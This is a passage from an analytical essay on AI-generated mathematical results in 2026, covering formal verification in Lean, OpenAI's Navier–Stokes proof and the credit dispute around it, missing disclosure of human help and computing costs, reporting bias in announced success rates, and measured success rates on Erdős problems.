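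On 10 October, Leech and colleagues put the share of problems with a complete Lean proof at 42 per cent, which would be about 156 of the 372. Quanta Magazine wrote in November that about a third of the results came with formal proofs. Neither explains the difference, but they may have counted different things, or OpenAI may have added proofs in the first few days. By either count, more than half of the results initially depended on ordinary checking.

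When Leech and colleagues made their count, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Checking that is much less work than reading the proofs. For example, one paper gives a 199-page proof that the Riemann zeta function, which governs the spacing of the primes, has no zeros in a region where the Riemann hypothesis implies there are none. The formal statement of this result is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition of the zeta function, so there is little room for mistranslation.

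When OpenAI released the manuscripts, it warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", according to *OpenAI Math Collection*, an outside catalogue of part of the release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the three on 7 October because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one paper, and therefore a construction that the other two used. By 10 October another 14 proofs had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues call normal for research at the frontier.

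Together, the withdrawals and repairs affected 17 proofs, equivalent to about 2 per cent of the 722 manuscripts. This counts only errors found in the first four days, when few people could have read more than a handful of the papers closely, so the true share of papers with errors was probably higher. The withdrawals were more serious than the repairs, since most gaps in a proof can be repaired.

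The three withdrawals also show how an error spreads when papers rely on one another. The release contains a 62-page proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof uses two other new results from the release, so an error in either could invalidate it. A complete Lean proof avoids this danger because it must include a proof of everything it uses. Any result left unproved would appear as an added axiom.

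### How automatic translation changes the cost

Writing a formal proof used to be slow work for specialists, so mathematicians rarely did it for new research. Using AI to translate mathematics into formal language, known as autoformalization, was still unreliable in the spring of 2026. In May, Meta claimed in a paper to have formalized 26 mathematics textbooks, but Quanta Magazine reported that the result was full of errors.

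The tools improved quickly over the summer. *LeanMarathon* (June 2026) reports that its harness for translating research papers formalized two papers on Erdős problems. Given the text of each paper and a separate file of the theorems to prove, the harness completed all seven theorems, with 258 lemmas and theorems along the way. Aristotle failed on both papers after tens of hours. One of the papers contains the solution to Problem 1051 found by an agent built on Gemini, so an argument that an AI system first wrote in prose has now been formally checked.

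In September Anthropic used a large group of AI agents to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The agents wrote about 13 million lines of code in 11 days, and experts concluded that the translation was sound. By 9 November Anthropic could do it in 30 hours. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who works on formal proofs, expects that people will soon formalize new research while it is being done. Axiom Math's formalizations in November included the classification of finite simple groups and the Stacks Project, a huge online textbook of algebraic geometry. Independent experts told Quanta that they were satisfied with the company's work.

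The time a person needs to check a proof now depends much less on the proof's length. If the statement uses only familiar definitions from Mathlib, a specialist may need to read just a few lines, even when the proof runs to millions. Problems that need many new definitions still take longer, because an error in any definition can change what the theorem means. Some research cannot be expressed in Mathlib's existing language at all, and for now experts still have to read its proofs to check them.

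Readers should therefore hold announcements to a higher standard. In 2025 a company could reasonably say that formalizing a long proof would take years. By the end of 2026 a company that announces a major AI result without a formal proof should explain why, at least in fields that Mathlib covers well.

### Correct proofs that nobody understands

A computer can check a proof without anyone learning why the theorem is true. Lean breaks an argument into steps so small that the main idea is hard to find, and automatic translation into Lean won't necessarily make it clearer. Nobody would try to learn how to prove Fermat's Last Theorem from Anthropic's 13 million lines of code, but specialists can read the original papers instead. If a proof exists only as code, they have no paper to read. Even a proof published in papers may not be fully understood. According to Quanta, no person had ever fully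 understood the classification of finite simple groups.

Problem 728 shows what translating a proof back into prose can add. The AI systems' final product was a Lean file, which Sothanaphan rewrote as ordinary mathematics with help from people on Bloom's site. The proof sets n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k, so that a + b − n = k. It then has to show that the number of ways to choose k things from m + k divides the number of ways to choose m things from 2m. To do this, it compares how many times each prime divides the two numbers.

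Ernst Kummer proved that the number of times a prime p divides the second number equals the number of carries when one adds m to itself in base p. If m is 3, the second number is 20, the number of ways to choose 3 things from 6. Adding 3 to itself in binary, 11 + 11, produces two carries, and 2 divides 20 exactly twice. The proof therefore has to show that some m produces many carries for every small prime, while none of the numbers from m + 1 to m + k is divisible by an unusually high power of a small prime. It does this by counting the values of m between M and 2M that fail, for a large number M. There are too few of them to fill the range, so at least one value works.

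Once the argument was in this form, mathematicians could see how it related to earlier work by Erdős and by Carl Pomerance. Pomerance then extended his own methods to get similar results. Modified versions of the AI's argument also solved two more Erdős problems, 729 and 401. For its October release, OpenAI says it will fund workshops and conferences to help mathematicians understand major results produced by AI.

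## How much came from people and how much computing it took

Readers learn little about an AI system from a new, correct proof unless they also know what people contributed and how much computing it took. If a specialist supplied the central idea and a model filled in the calculations, the theorem is evidence that models make useful assistants. If the model needed only the problem statement and a few hundred dollars of computing, a graduate student could reasonably hope to solve similar problems with it. If it needed several million dollars of computing, almost nobody outside the company could use it that way until prices fell.

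### Where people can contribute

People can shape a result without writing any of the proof. Several of these examples come from OpenAI's description of how it attempted the First Proof problems in February 2026.

- They choose the problem, as Sawhney did with Problem 339.
- They split the problem into parts, or start with an easier relative of it, as OpenAI did before its Navier–Stokes proof.
- They hint at a method. In February OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked fruitful in earlier attempts.
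- They reject bad drafts, as Ryu did for about twelve hours. OpenAI also asked its model to expand or clarify parts of some proofs after experts had commented on them.
- They pick the best of many runs. For some of the First Proof problems, OpenAI's staff chose the best of a few attempts.
- They write up the result. For the ten results of August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, people prepared the manuscripts with the same model that had found the proofs.

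A person who gives hints or rejects attempts contributes mathematical knowledge to the work. Picking the best run adds no ideas to the proof, but it makes the model look more reliable than it is, as does trying many problems. With formal proofs, Lean can pick out the successful run, so nobody has to read the failed drafts.

### Three levels of contribution

A result counts as found by AI if a model produced the central argument or object and people only set the problem, checked the answer and wrote it up. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture is an example. The conjecture limits how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the model built a highly symmetrical grid in a higher dimension and flattened it onto the plane. This gave more unit-distance pairs than a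 square grid does. OpenAI then privately asked Gowers and other mathematicians to verify the proof.

A result was developed jointly if people and a model both supplied essential steps. For Problem 848, for example, GPT-5 supplied the key idea, and Sawhney and Sellke turned it into a proof.

A result is AI-assisted if the mathematics came from people and the model did supporting work, such as searching the literature, checking a draft or translating a proof into Lean. The solution to Problem 339 is at most AI-assisted, since ChatGPT only retrieved it. Weil's October 2025 post in effect presented ten AI-assisted results as AI discoveries.

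These labels describe who had the ideas, but not how much computing the work took. A proof from a single run that used little computing and a proof from thousands of agents can both count as found by AI.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. One of the Clay Mathematics Institute's Millennium Prize Problems is to determine whether a flow that starts smooth can reach unlimited speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call a blowup or singularity. The official problem has four versions. Solving A or B means proving that the flow always stays smooth, while solving C or D means proving that it can break down, possibly under a smooth outside force. The Euler equations describe the simpler case of a fluid without viscosity, or internal friction.

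OpenAI announced a blowup with a smooth force on 8 September 2026. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, its proof owed a lot to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid. Their strategy combines infinitely many layers of flow, each well behaved. Tao (2026) explains on Mastodon that each new layer is a small, rapidly varying correction, which the slower motion underneath amplifies exponentially until the correction dominates. Each layer needs only a smooth force, but the forces can add up to a rough one. By 2023 Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had a blowup for a version of the Euler equations with a rough force, but they still needed a way to keep the total force smooth.

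OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company's staff ran the project. On 1 September they heard rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and they decided to try an unreleased model, in training since 28 August, on all the open ones and a few other problems. Different groups of agents received different versions of each problem. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet.

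The staff also set some easier problems, including the Euler equations without an outside force, for which nearly 100 agents found a blowup in about 50 hours. The staff then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target, moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution. They encouraged the groups to explore different approaches, and later used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect and share each group's most useful insights. With this guidance, a group of about 10,000 agents found the proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalize and verify it in Lean.

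The work on Navier–Stokes used about 130 billion output tokens (words or pieces of words that the model writes). OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the Navier–Stokes tokens would cost about $6.5 million.

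OpenAI says AI found this proof. Sébastien Bubeck says the team had no research-level expertise in fluid dynamics and could not have contributed meaningfully to the mathematics. But the staff made decisions a research supervisor would normally make, such as which problem to pursue, which earlier result to build on and when to pool ideas. In a message to Alpöge, Bubeck described this as "very little human input". Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, said this was untrue because an entire team had worked on the problem. Bubeck's description is reasonable for the mathematical ideas but not for the management of the project.

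### The dispute over credit

Buckmaster and Alpöge had spent about a year on the same family of problems, with help from Claude and Codex. They started from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's programme, and by 22 August they had a Lean-verified proof of blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force. Buckmaster called the model's first written proof of the result the most horrendous he had ever read, and the pair wanted time to make it readable. But after word of their progress reached OpenAI, the pair published in a hurry just before midnight on 7 September, about 12 hours before OpenAI announced its own proof.

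Buckmaster had two main concerns about where OpenAI's proof came from. He and Alpöge had put their drafts into Codex throughout the project, and when he asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on those sessions, he got no answer. He also found it suspicious that the model had used an outside force, because he knew of almost nobody else taking that route. He stressed that he did not know whether OpenAI had used their data and that he was not accusing anyone.

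OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before its release, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It acknowledged that the pair had reached the Euler result with a force first. It also wrote that "de-identified data" from their use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. Bubeck told reporters that the model had solved the Euler problem by totally different means, but Scientific American notes that the model's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's.

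They also disagree about what happened in private. Buckmaster says Bubeck twice said he wanted Alpöge removed from authorship, and asked why Buckmaster would ruin his own career by going public. In TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, Bubeck says he never asked to take Alpöge's name off Alpöge's own work, and that they were discussing whether an employee of a rival company could be an author of a rewrite of OpenAI's proof. He apologised for the remark about Buckmaster's career.

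The similar method is weaker evidence of copying than it may seem, because Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's results were already public, the agents could read a stored copy of the internet, and OpenAI had assigned agents to all four versions of the problem. OpenAI says nobody looked up the pair's data, but that does not answer Buckmaster's question about training. TNW points out that answering it would require knowing which OpenAI products and plans the pair used, whether OpenAI could train on that data, and what the agents' logs contain.

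Buckmaster and Alpöge had an unverified proof only for a somewhat easier version of Navier–Stokes, so even if the drafts did influence the model, it would still have had to solve the rest. In that case, the model's proof would be less original and Buckmaster and Alpöge would deserve more of the credit, but it would still be a major achievement for AI.

The formal proof does not show who deserves credit. Torres (2026), in *No. 025*, an issue of a newsletter about AI and science, quotes the mathematician Olga Holtz as saying that Lean "cannot, by itself, settle scientific credit". The newsletter also reports a similar complaint from Andreas Thom and Gabor Kun, who believe that an OpenAI model absorbed their ChatGPT discussions and used them in one of the August results, the construction of a non-sofic group.

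On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster released a proof that Navier–Stokes can blow up with no outside force. The result is stronger than OpenAI's, because the prize problem allows a smooth force but does not require one. Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes the strategy as one experts had expected might work. The strategy is to compute an approximate solution that repeats its own pattern at ever smaller scales, then prove that an exact solution lies close to it. The proof has a Lean version, but Tao says the paper still needs work to become a professionally written proof. With Matei Coiculescu, the pair also published a more readable proof of blow-up for the Euler equations without a force. Tao reports heavy use of AI in both proofs but does not say which ideas came from the models, so it is unclear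 whether they are joint results or mostly found by AI.

### One agent and one prompt

OpenAI says a single agent with a single prompt produced almost all of the 372 results in its October release, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). OpenAI reports that the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate this at 1 to 20 million tokens, costing $100 to $1,000. The Navier–Stokes proof took at least 6,500 times as many tokens.

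This was a big change from February. In *Takeaways from the First-Proof Trenches*, Armstrong, Kempe and Munos, who had tried the First Proof problems, began their list of lessons with "One prompt isn't enough". The October problems were different, so the comparison is loose, but people evidently had to do much less to get a proof from the newer model.

Three hours is an average, and some results took far more. OpenAI says its result on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function did not come from the standard procedure, which Leech and colleagues take to mean that it used much more computing. The average also leaves out the problems the model failed to solve. If the model spent three hours on each of the roughly 4,000 problems, that comes to about 32 hours per published result.

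A single prompt can also contain a hint, and the published result may be one of several runs of the same prompt. For most of the October results, readers have to take OpenAI's word that neither happened.

### What OpenAI published about its methods

| Release | Prompts | Record of the reasoning | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten results, August 2026 | None | Narrations written by the model | About $2,000 for all ten |
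| Navier–Stokes, September 2026 | Offered privately to Buckmaster and Alpöge | A summary of what staff and agents did | About 130 billion output tokens |
| 372 results, October 2026 | For ten results | Summaries for the same ten | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result |

None of these releases came with complete logs. For the August release, Willison (2026) explains, a model wrote an account of how each proof was developed, based on reasoning that OpenAI did not publish. Such an account can help a mathematician understand the proof, but it may leave out failed approaches or help from people. Leech and colleagues similarly object to OpenAI calling its October summaries "reasoning traces". Some earlier work may have no full record to publish. The Stack reports that OpenAI's researchers did not keep clear transcripts of their First Proof attempts.

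OpenAI wrote that the tokens needed to find the August solutions would cost roughly $2,000. This most naturally means $2,000 in total, or about $200 per result, but Willison took it to mean up to $2,000 for each. The figure doesn't seem to cover writing the manuscripts or formalizing the proofs, and OpenAI did not say what it had spent on problems the model failed to solve.

### What a complete disclosure would contain

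The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* warns that companies often announce results in press releases or blog posts without the information scientists need to evaluate them. An advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) after receiving more than 600 replies to a survey of mathematicians. That document goes further than the declaration, asking companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use. It also restates the norm that a paper's authors should understand its argument, verify it themselves and take full responsibility for it. OpenAI says it drew on the group's advice for the October release.

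To judge what people and computing contributed, a reader would need:

- every prompt, including follow-ups and any material supplied with them
- who chose the problem, and what else they tried
- the model version, harness and tools, what the model could look up, and whether its training data might include unpublished work on the problem
- the number of agents and runs, with the tokens and cost of the failed runs and of the formalization listed separately
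- the logs of the successful run, and how anyone selected it
- who wrote the paper, and who understands the proof

Outside the companies, Epoch AI already meets much of this standard with FrontierMath Erdős. It publishes the code and problems and by default gives each system $300 of computing per problem.

Companies have some good reasons not to publish everything. The agents working on Navier–Stokes exchanged 2.7 million messages, which nobody will read in full, and a company may not want competitors to study the reasoning of an unreleased model. Prompts are usually much shorter and are the first place to look for a hint from a person, so a company that withholds them should explain why.

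A verified proof is correct even if its announcement leaves out how much people helped or how much computing it took. But without those details, readers can't assume that the model worked alone, that it would succeed again or that a public model could do the same. Leaving them out is weak evidence of substantial human help, because a company has every reason to advertise a cheap, unaided success, as OpenAI did in October, but it doesn't show that people did most of the work. Judging by the releases of 2026, an unstated cost could be anywhere from about $200 to several million dollars, so a mathematician can't tell whether she could afford to try the same thing.

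## How unreported failures distort the picture

A reader could know every prompt, cost and human contribution behind an AI proof and still not know how often the same system fails. The usual reason is reporting bias, the tendency to announce successes and keep quiet about failures. A company can cherry-pick, showing chosen results as if they were typical, but the same distortion arises without dishonesty when hundreds of people each try a problem and only the few who succeed post about it. Even if every post is accurate, together they can make the system seem much more reliable than it is.

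### From an attempt to a headline

Between an attempt and what the public sees, people choose which problems to try, which outcomes to announce and which announcements to pass on.

The choice of problems can raise the success rate even if people report every outcome. A mathematician who picks problems because they look approachable, as Sawhney did with Problem 339, will see more successes than one who picks at random. In March 2026 Tao told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in an interview, *Terence Tao*, that AI had helped to solve about 50 Erdős problems, and that almost all of them had basically no literature.

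This choice can also make the models look weaker than they are. Tao noticed in January that fully autonomous solutions tended to be simple, and The Decoder reports that he attributed this partly to which problems people left to the models. People can easily run an unsupervised model on hundreds of problems, so they use it on the many obscure ones, which often have straightforward solutions. On harder problems, they tend to plan the strategy themselves and leave key calculations to the model.

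Most failures disappear when people decide what to announce. Tao (2026) wrote in a post on 17 January that a person or company whose AI tool makes no real progress on an open problem has little incentive to say so. Scientists say such results end up in the "file drawer". *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) argues that leaving failures there used to be rational, because finding somebody else's failed attempt took more effort than repeating it, and that language models have reversed this by making large numbers of failures searchable.

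AI failures in mathematics also take work to confirm. They are often long, plausible proofs with a mistake in them, and somebody has to find the mistake before anyone can report a failure. Few people will do that for a problem they tried on a whim.

Finally, Tao points out that a negative result is less likely to go viral even when someone posts it. The Decoder covered the AI proof of Problem 281 and a new database of mostly failed attempts in one short article, and its headline began with the proof. Readers who saw only posts about the proof would not have learned that most attempts fail.

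### What announcements leave out

In his essay of August 2026, Tao writes that most of the evidence about AI and research mathematics does not come from controlled conditions. Besides reporting bias, he blames incentives that have nothing to do with science, and he complains that people sometimes confuse whether a claim about AI is true with whether they would like it to be. He lists four things that announcements frequently leave out:

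- the number of attempts
- the amount of human scaffolding, meaning the guidance and preparation that people provided
- the computing used
- the degree of contamination with earlier literature

Adamczewski and Bloom describe announced solutions as "a numerator without a denominator". They add a fifth gap, which is that nobody systematically gives the same problems to different models. Without such comparisons, we can't tell which current model is best, or whether an older one could already have found the same proof.

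The best-known announcements of the summer omitted the number of attempts. *OEIS Open* (2026), a paper that tests models on conjectures about whole-number sequences, criticizes this omission for the unit distance result in May, the Jacobian counterexample in July and OpenAI's ten results in August. eWeek quotes OpenAI as saying that it had evaluated the model behind the unit distance result on "a collection of Erdős problems", which could mean ten problems or several hundred.

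OpenAI gave a cost for the ten August results but said nothing about failed attempts, as both Willison and an expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems* pointed out. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of a Mastodon server for mathematicians, passed on a rumour from Frank Calegari's blog that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems to get its ten solutions. Nobody has confirmed the rumour, but if it is true, the success rate was about 2 per cent.

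A low success rate also raises the cost of a solution. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, a solution costs c/p on average. If the rumour is right and failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each August solution cost 50 times the announced amount once failures are counted. That is $10,000 if OpenAI meant $200 per result, or $100,000 if it meant $2,000. Even $10,000 would be cheap for a result that specialists had wanted for decades, but a mathematician who budgeted $200 for her own problem would probably not get a solution.

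OpenAI was more open in October. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company disclosed the total of about 4,000 problems that month.

### How a rate of 2 per cent can look like 67 per cent

Suppose that a system solves a share p of the problems people give it, that people report every success, and that they report each failure with probability r. Among the reported attempts, the share of successes is then

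p / (p + r(1 − p))

If 1,000 attempts have a success rate of p = 2 per cent, and people report every success but only r = 1 per cent of failures, the public sees 20 successes and about 10 of the 980 failures. The success rate then appears to be about 67 per cent.

The value of r can be as low as 1 per cent because failures are both reported less often than successes and spread less widely. If people post one failure in ten, and a posted failure reaches one-tenth as many readers as a posted success, the effective value of r for those readers is 1 per cent. If people also leave some successes unreported, the same formula works with r as the chance of reporting a failure divided by the chance of reporting a success.

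| True success rate | Apparent rate if people report every failure | One failure in 10 | One failure in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 17% | 67% |
| 10% | 10% | 53% | 92% |
| 50% | 50% | 91% | 99% |

The last column shows that reporting bias makes every system look good and also makes systems look alike. A system that succeeds 50 per cent of the time is 25 times as reliable as one that succeeds 2 per cent of the time, but if people report only one in every 100 failures, the two appear to succeed 99 and 67 per cent of the time. If people report no failures, both appear to succeed every time.

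Published papers may have a similar bias. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (Jin, Ke and Sui, 2026) examined all 32,944 mathematics papers posted to the preprint server arXiv between 1 March and 20 August 2026. In 1,712 of them, the authors disclosed that AI had made a substantive contribution, such as helping to construct a proof. These papers dealt with named open problems in 717 cases, of which the survey classes 510 (71 per cent) as fully resolved, 93 as partially resolved, 103 as still open and 11 as unclear.

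The 71 per cent is not a reliable measure of AI's success rate. A language model assigned the labels from the papers' own descriptions, and Jin and colleagues warn that some of the papers may contain errors or repeat earlier work. People also did much of the mathematics in many of them. The main problem is that mathematicians write papers when they have something to show, and we don't know how much less likely failures are to be reported. If we count the 207 other cases as failures, a true success rate of 2 per cent would look like 71 per cent if failures were 0.8 per cent as likely as successes to end up in a paper, and a true rate of 50 per cent would look the same if they were 41 per cent as likely.

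The number of successes has the same weakness. Twenty announced solutions could come from 2,000 attempts, a success rate of 1 per cent, or from 200, a rate of 10 per cent. The announcements would look identical, but a user would need about 100 attempts per solution in the first case and about 10 in the second.

Growth in the number of successes is also ambiguous. Jin and colleagues found 73 papers with substantive AI contributions in March and 632 in the first 20 days of August. Models improved considerably over those months, but many more mathematicians were also using them, and doubling the number of attempts doubles the number of successes even if the model stays the same. Jiang and colleagues note that Tao's wiki of AI contributions to the Erdős problems lists more human–AI collaborations than standalone AI results, but that this reflects what people chose to record, since the wiki omits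 the number of attempts of either kind.

### Two early attempts to publish failures

In October 2025 the computer scientist Václav Rozhoň gave GPT-5 about 50 open problems. His prompts contained only the problem and sometimes a generic instruction, such as telling the model it was a research mathematician. He got "a few" results he considered nontrivial and published two of them, both written entirely by the model.

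One concerned tilings of the plane by polygons. A recent paper had shown that such tilings can be divided into finitely many parts, each of which repeats periodically. Rozhoň asked whether the whole tiling must also repeat, and GPT-5 found an example that does not.

The other result concerned a theorem about two functions, f and g. The theorem applies when f and g never take the same value at the same point and, for every value, at least one of them takes it at most n times. The points can then be divided into 2n + 1 groups so that within a group no value of f is also a value of g. A booklet of open problems included the question of whether 2n + 1 groups are still enough for more than two functions. GPT-5 constructed an example with k functions that needs at least kn groups, which is more than 2n + 1 when k is at least 3 and n is at least 2.

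Rozhoň wrote that the two questions could "only barely" be called open problems, since they were not well known and the people who had asked them would probably have solved them with more time. His report was unusual for the time because it included the approximate number of problems tried. But "about 50" and "a few" allow only a rough estimate of the success rate, perhaps 4 to 10 per cent. Without a list of the failed problems, nobody else can tell how hard they were or try them again on a newer model.

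Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven created a public database, *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, that records unsuccessful attempts as well as successful ones. The problems come from Bloom's site and from MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for professional mathematicians. GPT-5.2 Pro made most of the attempts, but the database also accepts those by comparable models such as Gemini Deep Think and Claude Opus 4.5.

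In the database, "solved" means only that the model claimed to have solved the problem. Separate labels record reviewers' judgments: incorrect, trivial, already known, a technicality (a correct answer to something other than the intended problem), partial, plausible or accepted, which requires a citation. These labels cover many of the mistakes that can inflate a count of AI solutions. The success rate depends heavily on which labels count as success, and unreviewed attempts could contain correct proofs that nobody has read.

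Tao recommended the database in his January post and concluded from it that the true success rate on the Erdős problems was "a percentage point or two". With more than 600 problems open, that still meant roughly 6 to 12 solutions, which he considered impressive. But the great majority of the solutions were to easier problems, and he saw no sign that AI could solve the typical Erdős problem.

This rate is now mainly of historical interest, since it describes models from the winter of 2025–26. The database also relies on volunteers, who may be more likely to contribute attempts that look promising. Still, the rate showed how misleading the publicity was when social media was full of posts about solved Erdős problems.

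### Repeated attempts at the same problem

A 2 per cent success rate could mean that every problem has a 2 per cent chance of being solved at each attempt, so that repeated attempts would solve more of them. It could also mean that the model solves two problems in a hundred every time and cannot solve the other 98, however often it tries. Tao's statements fit either interpretation. His January post describes 1 to 2 per cent as a success rate, while The Decoder reports a similar estimate from him as the share of open Erdős problems that were simple enough for AI to solve with minimal help.

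A single attempt at each of 100 problems gives about two solutions in either case, so we need more attempts, say fifty at each problem, to determine which description is right. If every problem has a 2 per cent chance of being solved at each attempt and the attempts are independent, the model fails all fifty with probability 0.98^50, or about 36 per cent, so it solves about 64 per cent of the problems at least once. If it always solves the same two problems and never solves the rest, it still solves only 2 per cent. The middle column below shows an intermediate case, where ten of the 100 problems have a 20 per cent chance at each attempt and the other 90 have none.

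| Attempts per problem | Every problem has a 2% chance | Ten in 100 have a 20% chance | Two in 100 always fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 5 | 10% | 7% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 9% | 2% |
| 50 | 64% | 10% | 2% |

Real results lie between the two extremes. A model generates text partly at random, so two runs on the same problem can follow different approaches, and one may succeed where the other fails. This is why OpenAI's staff could gain something by choosing the best of a few attempts at some First Proof problems. But all the runs come from the same model. If a proof needs an idea that the model hardly ever produces, fifty more runs will probably miss it too.

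The early record of the Erdős problems is much closer to the right-hand side of the table. Tao told Patel that after the first wave of solutions, three separate efforts had leading models try every open problem on the list. They produced minor observations and some old papers, but no new solution by AI alone. If each of about 600 problems had had an independent 2 per cent chance of being solved in each effort, each effort would have solved about 12, and the chance of three efforts without a single solution would have been less than one in a thousand trillion. Tao did not say which models these efforts used or how much they spent, but no plausible detail would make the assumption of equal chances fit this result. The first wave had already covered most of the problems that those models could solve.

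Tao compares the models to machines that can jump two metres, set loose at night in a mountain range where some walls are a metre high and some cliffs more than a kilometre. They soon get over all the low walls, and after that more jumping achieves little. He expected the next big advance in the models to get them over a few more. In May, OpenAI's internal model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a much harder problem than any of the early ones. So retrying a problem with a better model is very different from retrying it with the same one.

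The table also helps explain why companies try long lists of problems. Making one attempt at each of 50 different problems yields one solution on average in all three cases. Making all 50 attempts at a single problem chosen at random yields 0.64 solutions on average in the left-hand case, 0.1 in the middle one and 0.02 in the right-hand one. A company that mainly wants some result to announce should therefore spread its attempts widely. As Tao told Patel, it can "buy scale" and then "pick the winners". A mathematician who cares about one particular problem can't spread her attempts this way, so her experience is likely to be much worse than the announcements suggest.

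Choosing the best of many attempts is not always misleading. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* reports that AI systems in 2025 often generated several solutions, graded them and submitted the strongest. The article compares this to several students working independently and handing in only their best answer. If each of four students has an even chance of solving a problem, and they can recognise a correct solution, the group succeeds 94 per cent of the time. Contestants work alone with pen and paper, for four and a half hours a day. In July 2025, Tao used the same competition to argue that an AI tool's apparent ability can vary by several orders of magnitude depending on its resources, the help it gets and how people report the results.

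If the harness selects the best attempt, anyone who buys the system gets the benefit. The extra attempts add to the price, so readers need to know the total cost of all the attempts. If company staff read the attempts and pick the best one, a customer would have to do the same work and may lack the expertise.

### What survives the bias

A correct solution proves that an AI system can solve the problem, even if many failed attempts went unreported. But those failures should lower expectations for the next attempt.

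A fixed list of problems also limits how much unreported failures can mislead. According to Tao, 50-odd Erdős problems had been solved with AI assistance by March 2026 and about 600 remained, so about 8 per cent had been solved this way. People may have made thousands of failed attempts, but that share is the same whether or not they reported them. It does not show how much of the work AI did or how often a single attempt succeeds. Without a fixed list, a count of solutions can mislead more, because people can keep adding easy problems until enough are solved.

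Failures are also weaker evidence than successes about what AI systems can do. A model that fails once may succeed on another run, with a better harness or after its next update. Reports of failures are most useful when they include the problem, the model, the number of runs and the budget, so that others can repeat the attempt later and see what has changed.

Tao told Patel that mathematicians need standard sets of challenge problems so that they don't have to rely on companies that publish only their wins. FrontierMath Erdős is one such set, and Bloom chose its problems before any model was tested on them. When the list is fixed in advance and every result is published, readers learn about failures that nobody might have chosen to announce. Formal proofs also make it clear which attempts failed, because an attempt counts as a failure if it ends without a proof that Lean accepts.

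## Success rates when every attempt is counted

In four large trials between December 2025 and October 2026, researchers gave AI systems open problems and published both the number attempted and the number solved. The best system in each trial found new solutions to between 1 and 6 per cent of its problems. The problems ranged from forgotten questions that a graduate student could answer to ones that had occupied specialists for decades. The models also improved a great deal during those ten months, so the rates mean little without the details of each trial.

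### Aletheia on 700 Erdős problems

Aletheia is a research agent that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini Deep Think model. It writes, checks and revises proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, as Liu describes. From 2 to 9 December 2025, Feng and colleagues ran it on all 700 problems that Bloom's site then marked as open. Including every open problem removes one of the biases in individual reports of success, which is that people may pick problems that look approachable.

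The team was too small to read 700 answers, so it read only the 212 that passed Aletheia's own check. Mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant fields, sorted these quickly, at the risk of some misjudgements, and picked 27 for specialists to examine closely. The team classed 12 of the 212 as ambiguous, for example because the question was open-ended, and graded the other 200.

| Stage | Number | Share of the 700 |
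|---|---|---|
| Passed Aletheia's own check | 212 | 30% |
| Clear enough to grade | 200 | 29% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 9% |
| Correct and about the intended problem | 13 | 1.9% |
| New, at least in part | 5 | 0.7% |
| New and complete | 2 | 0.3% |

Fifty of the 63 correct answers were mathematically worthless because they solved a problem Erdős had not meant to ask. Most often, nobody had told Aletheia which conventions Bloom's site uses, and it chose a different valid meaning for a technical term. For example, the "convolution" of two functions at a number n can be a sum over pairs of numbers that add up to n or over pairs that multiply to n. In other cases, the problem statement on the site or in Erdős's own work was incomplete. For Problem 75, Aletheia correctly solved a non-trivial question that had been copied accurately from one of Erdős's papers. The team discovered that Erdős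 had misstated the problem there only after consulting outside experts.

Of the 13 answers to the intended problems, five pointed to a published solution and three gave a solution that the team later found in the literature. The other five were new, but three of them, for Problems 654, 935 and 1040, answer only one part of a multi-part problem. The solution to Problem 652 is complete but follows immediately from published results, so only the solution to Problem 1051 is of wider interest. Feng and colleagues judge that none would make a research paper on its own and that some are at the level of exercises for graduate students. In notes from November 2026, Liu credits Aletheia with only four new solutions.

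Jiang and colleagues warn against treating 13 out of 700 as a success rate for proofs, because the 13 include literature searches and the 700 include problems that people had already solved. The literature searches affect the rate far more. Leaving out the eight answers that were already in the literature cuts it from 1.9 to 0.7 per cent. If another 100 of the problems had forgotten solutions, leaving those out too would raise it only to about 0.8 per cent.

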